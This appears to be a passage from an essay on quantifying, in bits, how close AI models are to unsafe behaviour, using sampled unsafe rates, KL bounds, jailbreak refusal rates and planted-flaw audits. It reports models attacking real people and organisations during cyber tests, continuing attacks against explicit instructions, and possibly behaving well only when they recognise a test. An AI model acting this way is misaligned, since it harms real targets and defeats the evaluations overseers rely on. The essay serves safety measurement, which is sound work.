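Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 made no attempts, so their runs give only a lower bound on the distance. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 when they didn't attack. GPT-5.5 might therefore attempt attacks much more often in scenarios where attacking is easier.

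The behavior also occurs outside simulations. The study followed an incident in July 2026, when models in one of AISI's own cyber tests acted against real people and organizations. AISI found unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs across several models, which is 3.6 bits for that test.

### Why a distance needs a distribution of prompts

One could object that no language model is far from unsafe behavior, because someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that elicits almost anything. This would defeat a claim that no such prompt exists. A distance in bits makes a weaker claim about how often unsafe outputs occur on a stated distribution of prompts:

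unsafe rate = Σ π(x)u(x).

Here π(x) is the probability of prompt x, and u(x) is the probability of an unsafe response to it. A prompt that always produces an unsafe response but appears once in a trillion prompts adds only one in a trillion to the rate. The distance can therefore be nearly 40 bits even when such a prompt exists.

Searching for the worst prompt therefore measures something different from sampling. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to matter in use, and can also miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. A search can show that an unsafe prompt exists, but failing to find one doesn't by itself put an upper bound on the unsafe rate.

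Choosing the prompt distribution is harder, because attackers don't send typical prompts, and a successful prompt may go from very rare to common once it becomes public. The KL limits above also apply to this kind of shift. If the model stays the same, the KL over prompt-response pairs equals the KL between the two prompt distributions.

Suppose harmful requests make up one in 1,000 prompts during testing, and later every prompt is a harmful request, with the relative frequencies of those requests unchanged. The KL divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the unsafe rate in testing was at most 0.0003, the KL divergence limits the new rate only to 89%. The largest likelihood ratio gives a much tighter limit here. No prompt has become more than 1,000 times as likely, so the new rate can't exceed 1,000 × 0.0003, or 30%.

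The choice of test can change which of two models looks safer. AISI's scenarios put Astra closer to harm than Sol, but other tests give the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post from a software security company, cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks that recorded 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If each flag came from a different task and Sol ran the same number of tasks, the distances are 10.6 bits for Astra and 9.5 for Sol.

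OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for Sol. Counting every non-refusal as unsafe gives 3.6 bits for Astra and 1.3 for Sol. These results are consistent with AISI's, because refusing a harmful request is different from staying within bounds during a long, frustrating task.

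Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap within a single model. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence to the record of Mythos 5's attack during the July incident, all indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. As the evidence accumulated, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. When it resumed the task instead, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A safety case based only on direct questions would have greatly overestimated the effort needed to elicit this behavior.

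### Models that recognize a test

Clean samples show little about deployment if the model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of test prompts and is always safe on those. Of 10,000 clean samples, only about 100 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test. Those 100 limit its unsafe rate on such prompts to 3%, so the distance is at least 5.1 bits instead of 11.7. If the model recognizes every test, the samples put no limit on its unsafe rate in deployment. A KL divergence measured on test prompts has the same weakness.

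This may explain some of the improvement in Anthropic's models. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The newer Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked much less. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the attack rate fell from 60% to 0.3%, a gain of 7.6 bits. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from a greater ability to recognize tests.

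Other forms of awareness can bias a test in the opposite direction. A model that believes nothing in its environment is real may attack more readily than it would in real use, and so look closer to harm than it is. In 89% of its runs in the later study, Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. Some of the gap between their test results may therefore come from how each model responded to the simulation.

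Souly and colleagues still consider Astra's behavior worrying. It sometimes attacked targets that it had described as probably real, and some of its reasons for thinking that targets were simulated were wrong. In one case it claimed that a 64-character string had 63 characters and so must be fake. They also point out that the attacks broke the instructions whether or not the targets were real.

An unsafe result is therefore still important evidence even if the model suspected it was in a simulation, but a clean result is weaker evidence if the model suspected a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Transformer, a publication about AI, raised the concern that Astra might behave well in alignment tests because it knows it is being tested.

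### How testers report effort

Testers usually report their effort in practical units. Souly and colleagues give the number of scenarios, runs per scenario and turns per run. AISI reports hours, tokens and dollars for its network test. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI also tracks how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak, which is a method that defeats a model's safety rules in general. That time rose from minutes to several hours over successive models.

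An unsafe rate converts directly into optimization power, but the time testers need to succeed doesn't. If testers tried prompts at random and at a constant speed, an increase from 10 minutes to five hours would mean success had become 30 times as rare, a gain of 4.9 bits. Real testers learn from their failures, share methods and use automated tools, so the same increase could correspond to a much larger or smaller change in the unsafe rate. None of these figures gives a KL divergence either, because calculating one requires comparing the model's output probabilities with those of another policy.

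AISI also reports that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable an agent appears. A model that fails at one computing budget may succeed at a higher one, so a failed attempt means little unless the budget is stated. In AISI's network test, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but AISI noted that better software around the model, more computing power or help from a person could improve the results.

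A developer could make hours of expert testing more informative by also giving the testers models with deliberately planted flaws. Suppose the testers found the flaw in nine out of ten such models within 1,000 hours and never reported a flaw in a model without one. A failed search of the same length on a new model would then divide the odds that it contained a similar flaw by ten, which is 3.3 bits of evidence against such a flaw. This figure doesn't measure how far the model is from unsafe behavior, and it applies only to flaws like the planted ones.
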